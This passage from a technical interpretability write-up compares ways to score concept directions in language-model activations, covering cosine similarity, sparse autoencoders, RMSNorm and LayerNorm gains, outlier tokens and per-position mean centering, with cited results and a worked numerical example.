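| CivilComments | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |
| IMDB | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |

Scaling changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points across the 28 combinations of model and dataset. It lowered accuracy in 13, raised it in 10 and made no difference in 5. The norm alone gave an accuracy between 45% and 58%, close to chance.

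Most of these comparisons are weak tests of the cosine, because norms at the last prompt token barely vary in the Llama and Qwen models (see the earlier table) and dividing by a nearly constant number changes little. Gemma-2-9B is a more informative test because its norms vary far more. Scaling lowered probe performance there by an average of 0.4 points, the largest loss of the seven models but still a small one. This shows that the information is still present after division, but a given fixed direction v may not recover it equally well, because v can't adjust to the scaled data as a trained probe's weights can.

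The norm-only test is easy to repeat on one's own data. The concept and neutral texts should have similar lengths. Otherwise, a norm that rises with length alone will look like concept signal when the concept texts are longer.

### Sparse autoencoders with a cosine score

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It scores each dictionary entry, called a feature, against the activation, keeps only the highest scores, and uses them as the weights. Researchers then try to interpret each feature as a concept. The score is usually a dot product, so the network selects features by comparing thousands of raw projections.

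Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replaced the dot product with

score = constant × ‖h‖ᵏ × cos θ

and let training choose the exponent k. (They also add a learned constant to each feature's score, and subtract a learned vector from h first, so that the cosine isn't measured from the raw origin.) With k = 1 this is the ordinary dot product up to a constant, and with k = 0 it is the cosine. They trained on 500 million tokens at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with a dictionary of 65,536 features.

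A single exponent shared by all features settled at 0.26. When each feature had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. Both versions reproduced activations as well as the standard autoencoder did, but their best single feature was more accurate at predicting a labeled concept, such as a text's language or topic. Averaged over eight datasets, that feature's accuracy was 0.667 with the dot product, 0.808 with the shared exponent and 0.813 with separate ones.

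The main cause seems to be competition between tokens and features with different norms. Most features in the standard dictionary had no counterpart in the cosine dictionary, and 86% of the activations of these unmatched features fell on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. A large norm scales up every dot product, so these tokens fill many of the available places regardless of their content.

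Naihin and Stambler also ran a test closer to the situation of someone with a fixed concept direction. Without changing any weights, they read trained dictionaries with the score not used in training. Probing accuracy followed the score used for reading rather than the one used in training, which suggests that part of the gain is available without retraining. This setting still favors the cosine more than ordinary projection scoring does, because thousands of features compete for about 80 places per token, while a single direction v has no competitors.

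The learned exponent of 0.26 is not evidence that a quarter of the norm carries concept signal, because scores in a sparse autoencoder are also used to rebuild the activation at its full size, which bounded cosines can't do. In an early run with pure cosine scores, the autoencoder explained less than 1% of the variance and 97% of its features stopped responding to any input. Another version, which used pure cosine scores but restored the norm after reconstruction, reached a probing accuracy of 0.783, achieving most of the best version's improvement.

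The exponents may also be low partly because training began at k = 0. At layer 27, the average of the separate exponents rose from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.36 after 500 million, and may still have been rising. This gives reason to doubt the paper's description of training as driving the exponent toward zero.

### Where the norm still matters

Naihin and Stambler also compared direction and norm without any autoencoder. They took random pairs of tokens from different prompts and swapped either the directions or the norms of their activations. At layer 18, swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping norms. Across three layers, the ratio ranged from 87 to 2,560.

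These ratios depend heavily on the size of the changes. Two random tokens usually point in different directions but have fairly similar norms, so swapping norms is a much smaller intervention. When the same researchers instead compared a random new direction with a norm scaled by factors between 0.5 and 5, direction still mattered more, but by a factor of 2.2 at layer 9, 3.5 at layer 18 and 11.6 at layer 27 rather than by hundreds.

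Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, matched the sizes. They moved each activation by the same Euclidean distance δ, either by stretching or shrinking it or by turning it toward a random direction. The two versions are

scale factor = 1 ± δ/‖h‖

angle = arccos(1 − δ² / (2‖h‖²))

For an activation with norm 20, a distance of 5 means a 25% change in the norm or a turn of about 14 degrees. They applied the changes to all tokens at layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model with LayerNorm. They then measured the effects on the loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next token, and on subject-verb agreement accuracy, which is how often the model gives a sentence like "The dogs run" a higher probability than "The dogs runs".

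| Distance moved | Measure | Norm changed | Direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Increase in loss | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 5 | Increase in loss | 0.70 | 3.76 |
| 5 | Drop in agreement accuracy (points) | 20.4 | 1.6 |

At a distance of 1, changing a vector's direction raised the loss 42.9 times as much as changing its norm. At a distance of 5, the ratio was only 5.4. But changing the norm harmed agreement far more than changing the direction did.

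The norm matters because it determines how easily later layers can change the stream's direction. Normalization makes the next layer compute the same update whatever the norm, but the model then adds that update to the stream itself, and a stream with a larger norm turns less. An update of norm 5 at right angles to the stream turns it by 27 degrees if the stream has norm 10, and by 14 degrees if it has norm 20. This also fits the increase in Naihin and Stambler's ratios with depth, since deeper in the model there are fewer remaining layers that a changed norm could affect.

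The same mechanism could help explain a result from steering. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations until they had a cosine of 0.7 with a concept direction. This raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, to 152 times the normal value. Making the rotated activations 20% larger lowered perplexity to 84 times the normal value, while the measured effect on the concept changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest instead that a larger vector has room for information besides the concept.

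None of this shows that the norm distinguishes concept texts from neutral ones. The norm does carry some information about syntax. Vardhan and Teja found that a probe on the norm alone identified a word's part of speech 29.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance and 81.6% for a probe on direction alone. The norm also had a correlation of 0.14 with a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, which is about 2% of the variance. Someone scoring a syntactic concept therefore has more reason to keep the norm than someone scoring toxicity.

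The loss pattern in Pythia also held in OPT-1.3B, another LayerNorm model, but not in TinyLlama-1.1B, the only RMSNorm model tested. There, small changes to an activation's norm did about five times as much damage as rotating it. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization explains the difference. One model is too few to establish that, and the result is hard to reconcile with Naihin and Stambler's findings in Qwen3-8B, which also uses RMSNorm. If TinyLlama's activations are much smaller than Pythia's, moving them a fixed distance could shrink some almost to zero, which would erase their content rather than just adjust their size.

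Naihin and Stambler report exceptions of their own. For each feature, they removed its direction from activations, measured how much the model's predictions changed, and checked whether the cosine or the dot product tracked this change better from token to token. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine was better for about 44% of features at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. In three LayerNorm models, the share instead fell from about 90% in shallow layers to between 40% and 57% in deep ones. The test favors the dot product somewhat, because the amount removed equals the raw projection.

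They suggest that LayerNorm preserves traces of magnitude because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates, but they didn't test this. The explanation is incomplete at best, since LayerNorm, like RMSNorm, cancels any factor that multiplies every coordinate. Whatever the cause, cosine scores need to be compared separately with the raw projection in deep layers of LayerNorm models and in shallow layers of any model.

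Much of the cosine's advantage in this test came from comparing tokens with different norms. In one set of runs, it was the better predictor for 80% to 87% of features over all tokens, but for only 40% to 70% within groups of tokens with similar norms. For projection scores, the choice between cosine and dot product therefore matters most where norms vary widely with length or token type, and matters very little elsewhere.

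The version with separate exponents did worse than the dot product on only one of the eight tasks, sentiment, where its accuracy was 0.880 against 0.915. Naihin and Stambler take this as a sign that the norm carries information about sentiment. But the version with a shared exponent reached 0.924, and Aparin and Gaintseva's norm-only probes were near chance on both of their sentiment datasets. Pure cosine scores did worst, at 0.795, so the norm may help a little on this task, but the evidence is weak.

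The choice of score can affect whether a concept appears to be above its baseline. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026), Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a drop in the norm brought the raw projection closer to baseline, while the cosine stayed above it.

### Cosine between activations

Sun and colleagues studied the cosine between pairs of activations, not the cosine with a concept direction, though their title could be read as a warning against cosine scores. They had three chat models play 30 characters in long dialogues, then tried to identify the character from an activation. One method took a vote among the 10 activations with the highest cosine to the one in question. The other was a linear probe, which learns a direction for each character. The scores below are AUROCs averaged over characters, so 0.5 is chance.

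| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine neighbors | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine neighbors within 10 dimensions taken from the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine neighbors within the 10 dimensions of largest variance | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

The activations contained information about the character, but their nearest neighbors by cosine often didn't reflect it. Neighbors by Euclidean distance, which takes the norm into account, scored within 0.02 of cosine neighbors, so dropping the norm didn't cause the problem. The cosine between two activations compares everything in them, including the topic, the wording and the point in the dialogue, and the character is a small part of that. Restricting the comparison to dimensions that were useful to the probe recovered much of the loss, while using the dimensions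 of largest variance made the results slightly worse.

The running example shows the same failure. In case A, the short concept text has a cosine of 0.982 with the short neutral text and 0.979 with the long concept text, so its nearest neighbor is the neutral text of the same length. The cosine with v, however, ranks both concept texts above both neutral ones. Its numerator contains only the component along v, so unrelated differences can affect the score only through the denominator.

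On single sentences labeled for sentiment, the gap between the probe and cosine neighbors was only 0.03 to 0.09. Subtracting the overall mean from the dialogue activations changed the neighbors' score by less than 0.005, so a shared offset doesn't explain the gap there. Projection scores have the same weakness when they compare a text's activation with the stored activation of an example of the concept, even if the code calls that example a concept vector. Subtracting the activation of a matched neutral example from the stored one before the comparison gives a difference direction, which is much closer to v.

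### Keeping part of the norm

Naihin and Stambler's formula can also serve as a score for a fixed concept direction. Dropping the constant, it is

‖h‖ᵏ × cos θ = (h · v) / ‖h‖¹⁻ᵏ

An exponent k between 0 and 1 removes part of the norm. If length doubles the whole activation, the raw projection doubles, but the score grows by a factor of 2ᵏ, which is a 20% increase for k = 0.26. Keeping part of the norm also means that scores are diluted less than under cosine similarity when length adds unrelated components. The following ratios divide the concept gap for long texts by the gap for short ones in the running example, so 1 means that length doesn't affect the gap.

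| Exponent k | Case A (offset) | Case B (scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw projection) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.26 | 0.61 | 1.20 |
| 0 (cosine) | 0.51 | 1.00 |

No exponent preserves the gap in both cases. An intermediate value can be a reasonable compromise if both effects are present and can't be separated, but it doesn't fully correct either one. It also loses the cosine's main advantage, exact cancellation, and its scores are harder to interpret because they measure neither the amount of the concept nor its share of the activation.

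There is no reason to copy 0.26 in particular. It was learned for reconstructing activations as well as distinguishing features, and even within Qwen3-8B the shared exponent was 0.03 at layer 9. Anyone who wants an intermediate exponent should choose it on separate texts that cover the full range of lengths, and keep it only if it beats both the raw projection and the plain cosine on texts not used to choose it.

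## Projecting after the model's own RMSNorm

Most current models already divide each activation by its size before passing it to a layer. One can therefore remove the norm from a projection score by recording the activation after that step instead of dividing by hand. The result resembles a cosine score, except that the model also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. These weights can shrink or enlarge a length effect.

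### A cosine with a reweighted direction

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm as a cheaper version of LayerNorm. It divides an activation by its root mean square, which for a vector with d coordinates is ‖h‖/√d, and multiplies the coordinates by learned gains:

RMSNorm(h) = √d × h/‖h‖ ⊙ g

Here g is the vector of gains, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The dot product with v is a sum of terms √d × hᵢgᵢvᵢ/‖h‖. Grouping each gain with v instead of h gives

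RMSNorm(h) · v = √d × (h/‖h‖) · (g ⊙ v)

The score is a constant multiple of the cosine between h and the reweighted direction g ⊙ v. If every gain is 1, it is √d times the cosine score, or 64 times in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

RMSNorm, like the cosine, cancels a pure scale effect regardless of the gains, so case B of the running example needs no further work. In case A, the result depends on the gains.

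| Text | Cosine score | Gains (2, 1, 0.5) | Gains (1, 2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short neutral | 0.139 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Short concept | 0.286 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Long neutral, case A | 0.184 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Long concept, case A | 0.259 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The first set of gains turns v = (0.8, 0.6, 0) into (1.6, 0.6, 0), which halves the weight of position relative to the concept. The neutral score then rises by only 2% with length, compared with 33% for the cosine. Swapping the first two gains gives (0.8, 1.2, 0), and the neutral score rises by 66% with length. The long neutral text then scores almost as high as the short concept text and passes a threshold set halfway between the scores of the two short texts. A model learns its gains to predict text, so there is no reason to expect them to suppress position in a concept direction.

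The gains don't help with dilution either. The concept gap falls by about half with length in all three columns, because RMSNorm divides by the norm before it applies the gains. Taking the cosine between RMSNorm(h) and v also divides by the norm of the reweighted activation. With the first set of gains, the gap then shrinks from 0.28 to 0.21, since the gain of 0.5 reduces the coordinate where length added the most. But the next layer doesn't do this extra division, so the score no longer measures what that layer receives.

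### Which norm, and which gains

A typical layer has one norm before attention and another before the feed-forward part (the MLP), and the model has a final norm before its output. The natural choice is the first norm that acts on the stream after the activation is recorded. For an activation taken at the end of a layer, that is the next layer's attention norm. The final norm suits questions about the model's output. Some models also normalize what a block adds to the stream, but those norms are the wrong choice because they don't act on the stream itself.

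RMSNorm changes an activation's direction only when its gains differ across dimensions, and these gains vary from norm to norm. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between activations and their normalized versions. In Llama-3-8B, the angle averaged 20 degrees for the attention norm and 25 for the MLP norm.

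Turning an activation by 20 degrees changes it only modestly as a whole, but can change a concept score a lot. If the activation's cosine with v is 0.1, the turn could move that cosine to anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.43.

Gemma-2 stores each RMSNorm gain as an offset w and multiplies by 1 + w, so code that multiplies by the stored weight zeroes every coordinate whose gain should be 1. A mean stored weight near zero often indicates this convention. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, warns that this check fails for Gemma's final norm, whose weights are large, and recommends confirming the form from the architecture.

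Software can also move the gains into the weights of the next layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) notes that this doesn't change what the model computes, because a linear layer always follows RMSNorm. TransformerLens, a widely used library for studying activations, does this by default. Its normalized activations then lack the gains, and projecting them gives √d times the plain cosine. Two versions of a model with identical outputs can therefore give different scores, so anyone reporting a score after RMSNorm needs to say whether it includes the gains.

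Older models use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates:

LayerNorm(h) = √d × (h − m)/‖h − m‖ ⊙ g + b

Every entry of the vector m is the mean of h's coordinates, and b is a learned shift that adds the constant b · v to every score. Subtracting m removes the part of h along the vector (1, 1, …, 1). Gupta and colleagues found that this part is usually very small. In six of their seven models, activations were on average within 1.3 degrees of a right angle to that vector. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where the average angle was 101 degrees and the removed part makes up about 4% of the squared norm of h.

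The gains then change the deleted direction. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, prove that LayerNorm outputs never vary along the vector of inverse gains (1/g₁, 1/g₂, …), and that RMSNorm has no such built-in direction. Any part of v along the inverse-gain vector adds a constant to LayerNorm scores. Because LayerNorm outputs don't vary along this vector, their covariance matrix has no inverse, which is a problem for whitening.

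### Estimating the direction again

The table above keeps the original v to isolate the effect of the gains. In practice, the direction should also come from normalized activations. Suppose the positive set contains the short concept text and its doubled version from case B, and the negative set contains only the short neutral text. The raw difference of means is (3.5, 0.5, 5), which points mostly along the irrelevant third coordinate because one positive activation is larger. If the activations go through RMSNorm first (with equal gains), the difference points along (0.98, −0.02, −0.19), which is almost entirely along the concept direction.

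Normalizing each set's raw mean can't safely replace normalizing each activation before averaging, because large activations dominate the raw mean. For example, the average of (10, 0) and (0, 30) is (5, 15), which points mostly along the second coordinate. Averaging the two vectors after normalizing them weights both coordinates equally.

Estimating the direction after normalization applies the gains twice, first to the difference of means and then to the activation being scored. Suppose the original positive and negative examples all had the same norm. With gains of (2, 1, 0.5), the new direction is proportional to (8, 3, 0), and the four scores in the order of the table are 0.38, 0.99, 0.30 and 0.61. With the first two gains swapped, they are 0.38, 0.55, 0.74 and 0.83. The long neutral text now scores above the short concept text, and the AUROC is back to the 0.75 of raw projections, so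 consistent normalization doesn't make up for examples that differ in length.

Another shortcut is to apply RMSNorm to the finished vector v, although v is a difference of means, not an activation, and the model never normalizes such a difference. Hollowell tried this with vectors for 171 emotions in Gemma-2-27B, a base model. Multiplying such a vector by the model's output matrix scores every token in the vocabulary, and a good vector for anger should give high scores to words like "rage". Hollowell compared the top tokens for twelve emotions with and without the final RMSNorm, at a layer two thirds of the way through the model.

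Normalization made the lists worse overall. "Guilt" dropped out of the top five for guilty, the list for sad filled with word fragments, and the lists for afraid and surprised began with unrelated fragments. The list for angry stayed clean, and the one for calm arguably improved. Hollowell attributes the problem to gains of up to about 82. He argues that the rest of a real activation limits the effect of such gains, whereas a difference vector has nothing to limit it.

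Large gains can certainly take over a direction. If v spreads evenly over Gemma's 4,608 coordinates and one gain is 82 while the others are 1, that one coordinate accounts for 59% of the squared norm of g ⊙ v. But the explanation is incomplete, because a gain multiplies its coordinate by the same factor whatever else the activation contains. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the rule for a small change u to an activation h. Before the gains, normalization turns it into

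(√d/‖h‖) × (u − the part of u along h)

Normalizing v by itself skips the subtraction and divides by the norm of v instead of the norm of h. The subtraction could matter when h is large on a high-gain coordinate, but Hollowell didn't test this. The comparison also relies on reading short lists of words, and it concerns how v relates to output tokens, not how activations project onto v. The comparison is a good reason not to normalize v directly, but only weak evidence against scoring normalized activations.

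### Probes before and after normalization

A more direct test is to check whether normalized activations still contain the information. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained probes to reconstruct the grammatical tree of a sentence from GPT-2 activations. Each probe is a linear map fitted to make the squared distance between two words match the number of steps between them in the tree. The score is the share of tree connections the probe recovers.

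The best probe on raw activations recovered 0.7755 of the connections, and the best one on normalized activations recovered 0.7741. Across all the probed points in the model, normalization lowered the score by 0.005 on average. The difference exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest points, where the norms of raw activations grow sharply.

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm rather than RMSNorm, but a linear probe can absorb the gains, the shift and the mean subtraction. It can't absorb the division by the size of each token's vector, so the comparison isolates the effect of that division. The result agrees with what Aparin and Gaintseva found for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, and it also covers syntax, where the norm is known to carry a little information. Each probe was trained only once, so the gap between the two best scores could easily be noise.

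As with the earlier probes, the result is less reassuring for a fixed concept direction, which can't undo unhelpful gains.

### Outlier coordinates and outlier tokens

In many models, a few coordinates have very large values at nearly every token. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found that RMSNorm gives these coordinates tiny gains. In one model they trained, most gains were close to 1, but the outlier coordinate's was as low as 0.004. The outlier increases the norm, so RMSNorm shrinks all the other coordinates, while the tiny gain leaves the outlier itself contributing almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues argue that models use these outliers to rescale the other coordinates. When they capped activations at 100 while training a 2-billion-parameter model with standard attention, training broke down.

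This gives RMSNorm one advantage over the plain cosine. If v has some weight on an outlier coordinate, that coordinate can dominate the cosine's numerator, while a gain of 0.004 nearly removes it from the RMSNorm score's numerator. Both denominators still include the outlier, so it dilutes both scores if it grows with text length.

Outlier tokens, such as the first token in many models, need separate treatment. Their large norm comes from a few coordinates whose values stay in nearly fixed proportions. Sun and colleagues show that dividing by the norm leaves those coordinates at moderate values and pushes the rest close to zero, so all outlier tokens become nearly the same vector. In the seven Llama and Qwen models they tested, at least 98% of vocabulary tokens became outliers when placed first. The normalized score of a first token therefore carries almost no information about the text.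 This applies to the middle layers, since early layers create the outliers and late ones cancel them.

As with averages of token cosines, normalization keeps an outlier token from dominating the mean score, but it is still better to exclude the token.

### What the next layer reads

The argument for this score is that the next layer of a pre-norm model receives only the normalized activation. That is a good reason to ignore the raw norm, but not a reason to project onto v in particular. The layer multiplies its input by large weight matrices, and v need not match any direction those matrices respond to. We can't tell what the layer responds to from the gains alone either, because the weights can absorb them. The score therefore measures how much of the concept is available to the layer, but not how much of it the layer uses.

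The raw norm also matters in later layers because, as noted earlier, the updates they add turn a larger activation less. In case B, the short concept text and its doubled version both have a cosine of 0.286 with the clean concept coordinate, and the next layer receives the same normalized input from both. If the following layers then add updates with a combined norm of 10, at right angles to both the activation and the concept coordinate, the cosine falls to 0.207 for the short text but only to 0.258 for the doubled one, which is 25% higher.

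Normalization also makes a score hard to split among the parts of a model. A raw projection is the exact sum of the contributions from the embedding and each layer. After normalization, removing one contribution also changes the norm that divides all the others. A standard shortcut is to hold that norm fixed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tested this shortcut on the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. It compared each head's estimated direct effect on the output with the effect measured by subtracting the head's contribution. The average error was 49% of the average effect.

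Which score to prefer depends on the claim. The projection after a layer's norm is the right measurement for claims about what that layer receives, with the direction estimated from the same normalized activations. The raw projection is better for claims about what persists through the rest of the model, or about which layer wrote the concept into the stream, because it keeps information that RMSNorm discards. If the only goal is to remove a scale effect, the plain cosine works just as well, and the gains don't affect how much position counts.

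## Subtracting the mean activation at each position

Per-position centering subtracts the average activation of neutral texts at the same position. This removes the position offset that stays in the score after dividing by the norm, whether by hand or through RMSNorm. Centering doesn't remove a factor that multiplies the whole activation, which dividing by the norm cancels.

### Splitting an activation into parts

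Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split every activation in a collection of texts into four parts:

activation = global mean + position part + context part + remainder

The global mean is the average activation over all texts and positions. The position part is the average over texts at one position, minus the global mean. The context part is the average over one text's positions, minus the global mean. The remainder is the activation minus these three components. This is the arithmetic of a two-way analysis of variance, with text and position as the factors.

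The position mean, μₜ, is the global mean plus the position part. Subtracting it leaves the context part and the remainder. A concept that is present throughout a text appears mainly in the context part, and one that is present at only a few tokens appears mainly in the remainder, so centering keeps both kinds of concept.

The four parts always add up to the activation, so their sum is not evidence that position acts as an offset. Any effect of position that isn't an offset goes into the remainder. For example, we can treat short and long as two positions and split the raw scores of the running example in the same way. In case A (offset), the remainder is zero for all four texts. In case B (scale), it is 0.4 or −0.4, because doubling changes the concept text's score more than the neutral text's.

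Song and Zhong measured the parts in several models, using 6,400 samples. The ranges below cover different collections of text.

| Model | How it encodes position | Relative size of the position part | Cosine between position and context parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vector added to each token | 0.76–0.84 | 0.04–0.05 |
| BERT | Learned vector added to each token | 0.76–0.78 | 0.04–0.05 |
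| BLOOM | Penalty on distance in attention | 0.30–0.31 | 0.15–0.16 |
| Llama 2 | Rotary | 0.07–0.21 | 0.19–0.32 |

The position part is much smaller in Llama 2 than in GPT-2, but it overlaps more with the content of the text. (Random vectors would give a cosine of about 0.1.) The offset in a projection score depends on both size and overlap, and multiplying the two columns for each collection gives 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-2 and 0.02 to 0.04 for Llama 2. This estimate is crude because it uses the context parts in place of a concept direction, but it suggests that a small position part doesn't guarantee a small offset.

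The relative size may also understate the effect of position in Llama 2. The model's extreme activations at the first period occur at a different position in each text, so they add a lot to the total variation but little to the position means.

### Position means in rotary models

Rotary encodings add no position vector to the residual stream, but mean activations still differ by position in models that use them. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, averaged activations by position over 32,000 texts of equal length. In their TinyLlama models, only about the first four positions had distinct means after the first layer, but by the seventh layer the means differed throughout the text. Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B showed the same pattern after the first layer.

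Dong and colleagues also explain how this can happen without a position vector. An attention output is a weighted average over the tokens so far. Attention heads give some tokens more weight than others, and a longer text is more likely to contain a heavily weighted token, so the mean output shifts quickly over the first positions and then levels off. If the weights were equal, the mean output over many texts would be the same at every position, because the expected value of an average doesn't depend on how many items go into it.

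*Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found individual coordinates that rise or fall steadily with position, whether or not the model had a position encoding. It traced these mainly to the causal mask. The mask creates differences between positions even before training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found that the first and last tokens influence the output of an untrained Qwen2 model far more than the middle ones, with or without rotary encoding, but it measured influence rather than mean activations.

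If information about absolute position comes from the causal mask, models without one should contain little of it. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) tested such models, in which every token attends in both directions. A linear probe for position explained 6% to 32% of the variance with rotary encoding, depending on the layer, and up to 99% with absolute encoding.

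Two other results fit less well. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) repeated identical tokens every 2,048 positions and found that their activations grew less alike with depth, which it attributes to the rotary encoding. But it compared every copy with the one at position 0, where many models have an outlier, so part of the divergence may come from that outlier rather than from the later positions. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that rotary models tend not to form separate position directions. Its models have a causal mask, but they are six-layer networks trained on artificial tasks with random token sequences, so the measurements on full language models are better evidence here.

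Whether a particular score needs centering depends on how much v · μₜ changes with t. If a plot of v · μₜ against t is flat compared with the concept gap, centering isn't needed.

### The centered score

The centered score is

v · (h − μₜ) = v · h − v · μₜ

To see what this removes, suppose that being at position t turns an activation h into aₜh + bₜ, and that neutral texts would otherwise have the mean activation m. The position mean is then aₜm + bₜ, and the centered score becomes

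v · (aₜh + bₜ − aₜm − bₜ) = aₜ × v · (h − m)

The offset bₜ has gone, whatever its direction, and the scale factor aₜ remains. Neutral texts average zero at every position.

The table applies this to the running example, using the two neutral texts for the position means. It also shows the result of subtracting a single global mean, which is the average of the two neutral scores in each case. The last column divides the centered score by the standard deviation of neutral scores at that length. The example has only one neutral text per length, so we assume a standard deviation of 0.8 for short texts in both cases, and for long texts 0.8 in case A and 1.6 in case B.

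| Text | Raw score | Minus global mean | Minus position mean | Then divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, short neutral | 1.4 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Case A, short concept | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Case A, long neutral | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Case A, long concept | 5.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Case B, short neutral | 1.4 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Case B, short concept | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Case B, long neutral | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
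| Case B, long concept | 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2 |

Per-position centering fully corrects case A, even with the contaminated direction v = (0.8, 0.6, 0). Cosine similarity got the order right there but halved the gap.

Subtracting a global mean shifts every raw projection score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change and the AUROC in case A stays at 0.75. Researchers often subtract one for other reasons. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) subtracts the mean over 100 baseline words to isolate the meaning of a concept word, and Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, subtract the mean over neutral prompts before they compute a concept direction. Global centering gives zero a useful meaning and changes cosine scores (see the section on cosine similarity), but it doesn't remove the effect of length on raw projections.

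In case B, the long concept text still scores twice as high as the short one. A threshold of 0.8, halfway between the two short texts, now puts all four texts on the correct side, but the wider spread makes errors more common. If neutral scores follow a normal distribution, 16% of short neutral texts and 31% of long ones exceed the threshold.

Dividing by the spread fixes this, since the factor aₜ multiplies the spread as well as the gap. It can also correct changes that centering misses. In Peng and colleagues' model of attention, discussed earlier, averaging over n tokens leaves the mean output unchanged but shrinks the spread around it as 1/√n, so only the spread would differ between positions.

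Dividing by the spread gives a correct measure of the amount of a concept only if the spread changes because of scale. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that activations vary along more dimensions at later positions, which they interpret as more information accumulating from the text. If the spread of neutral scores doubles for that reason while the gap stays at 1.6, dividing lowers the long concept text's score from 2 to 1. The lower score is reasonable for judging how unusual the text is among neutral texts of its length, but misleading as a measure of how much of the concept it contains. The gap test described earlier helps distinguish the two causes.

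Centering can also improve the direction itself. In the running example, the difference of means was (4, 3, 0). If the 3 units on the position coordinate arose only because the positive examples ended at later positions, subtracting the neutral mean at each position before taking the difference leaves (4, 0, 0), and v becomes (1, 0, 0), with no position component. Centering won't remove the 3 units if they came from something else.

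### Estimating the position means

For a fixed v, centering the scores requires only the average neutral score at each position, v · μₜ. Re-estimating v, whitening, or taking a cosine after centering requires the full vectors μₜ. A later section covers the order of centering and cosine normalization.

The reference texts should be neutral on the concept and otherwise resemble the texts to be scored. Yu and colleagues used 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens each, which have no topic to affect the means. Some evidence suggests that position effects carry over from random strings to ordinary text. Ruscio and colleagues found that absolute position explained an extra 1.2% of the variance in Llama's attention scores on natural text and 1.1% to 1.3% on random tokens. Song and Zhong found smooth position means in BLOOM on random tokens too. But random strings probably have a different global mean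 from real prose, so they are better for checking how v · μₜ changes with position than for deciding what score counts as neutral.

The reference texts should also begin with the same start marker and system prompt as the scored texts, because the first tokens shape the position means of later ones. When Dong and colleagues deleted the position part of roughly the first four tokens from the attention computation, the position means of later tokens had a cosine similarity with the original means of 0.21 in Llama-3-8B, 0.54 in Yi-9B and 0.74 in Qwen1.5-7B. These results show that the dependence exists, but they don't measure its size in ordinary use, because changing a system prompt is a much milder intervention than this deletion.

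Counting positions from the start of the text is the natural default because the causal mask's effect at each position depends on the number of earlier tokens. For chat responses, counting from the start of the response aligns their openings but mixes responses to short and long prompts. If prompt lengths vary a lot, the means should depend on both counts.

Scores read at the last prompt token need their own baseline. In a chat model that token usually belongs to the template, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the mean over ordinary words at the same position is a poor comparison. Counting positions from the end of the prompt lines up the template tokens but ignores prompt length. Reading the last token of many neutral prompts and estimating the average score as a function of prompt length solves both problems. Counting from the end of a response may also make sense if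 the concept direction overlaps with the model's estimate of how much it has left to write.

Each template token needs its own mean, since its activation depends on both the token and its position. Where every text has the same start marker, the activation at the first position equals its mean, so the centered score there is exactly zero. This is another reason to leave that token out of averages. Qwen models don't add a start marker, so their first token varies from text to text, and its mean is an average over outliers for different words. Yu and colleagues dropped the first 30 tokens. That is safe for long documents but impossible for a 20-token prompt, where separate means for the first few positions work better.

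The standard error of v · μₜ is the spread of neutral scores at position t divided by the square root of the number of neutral texts that reach that position. With a spread of 0.8, 25 texts give a standard error of 0.16, a tenth of the concept gap in the running example, and 400 texts give 0.04. Scoring more texts against the same mean doesn't reduce this error, because every score at that position shares it. The spread is harder to estimate, with a relative error of about 1/√(2n), or 10% with 50 texts.

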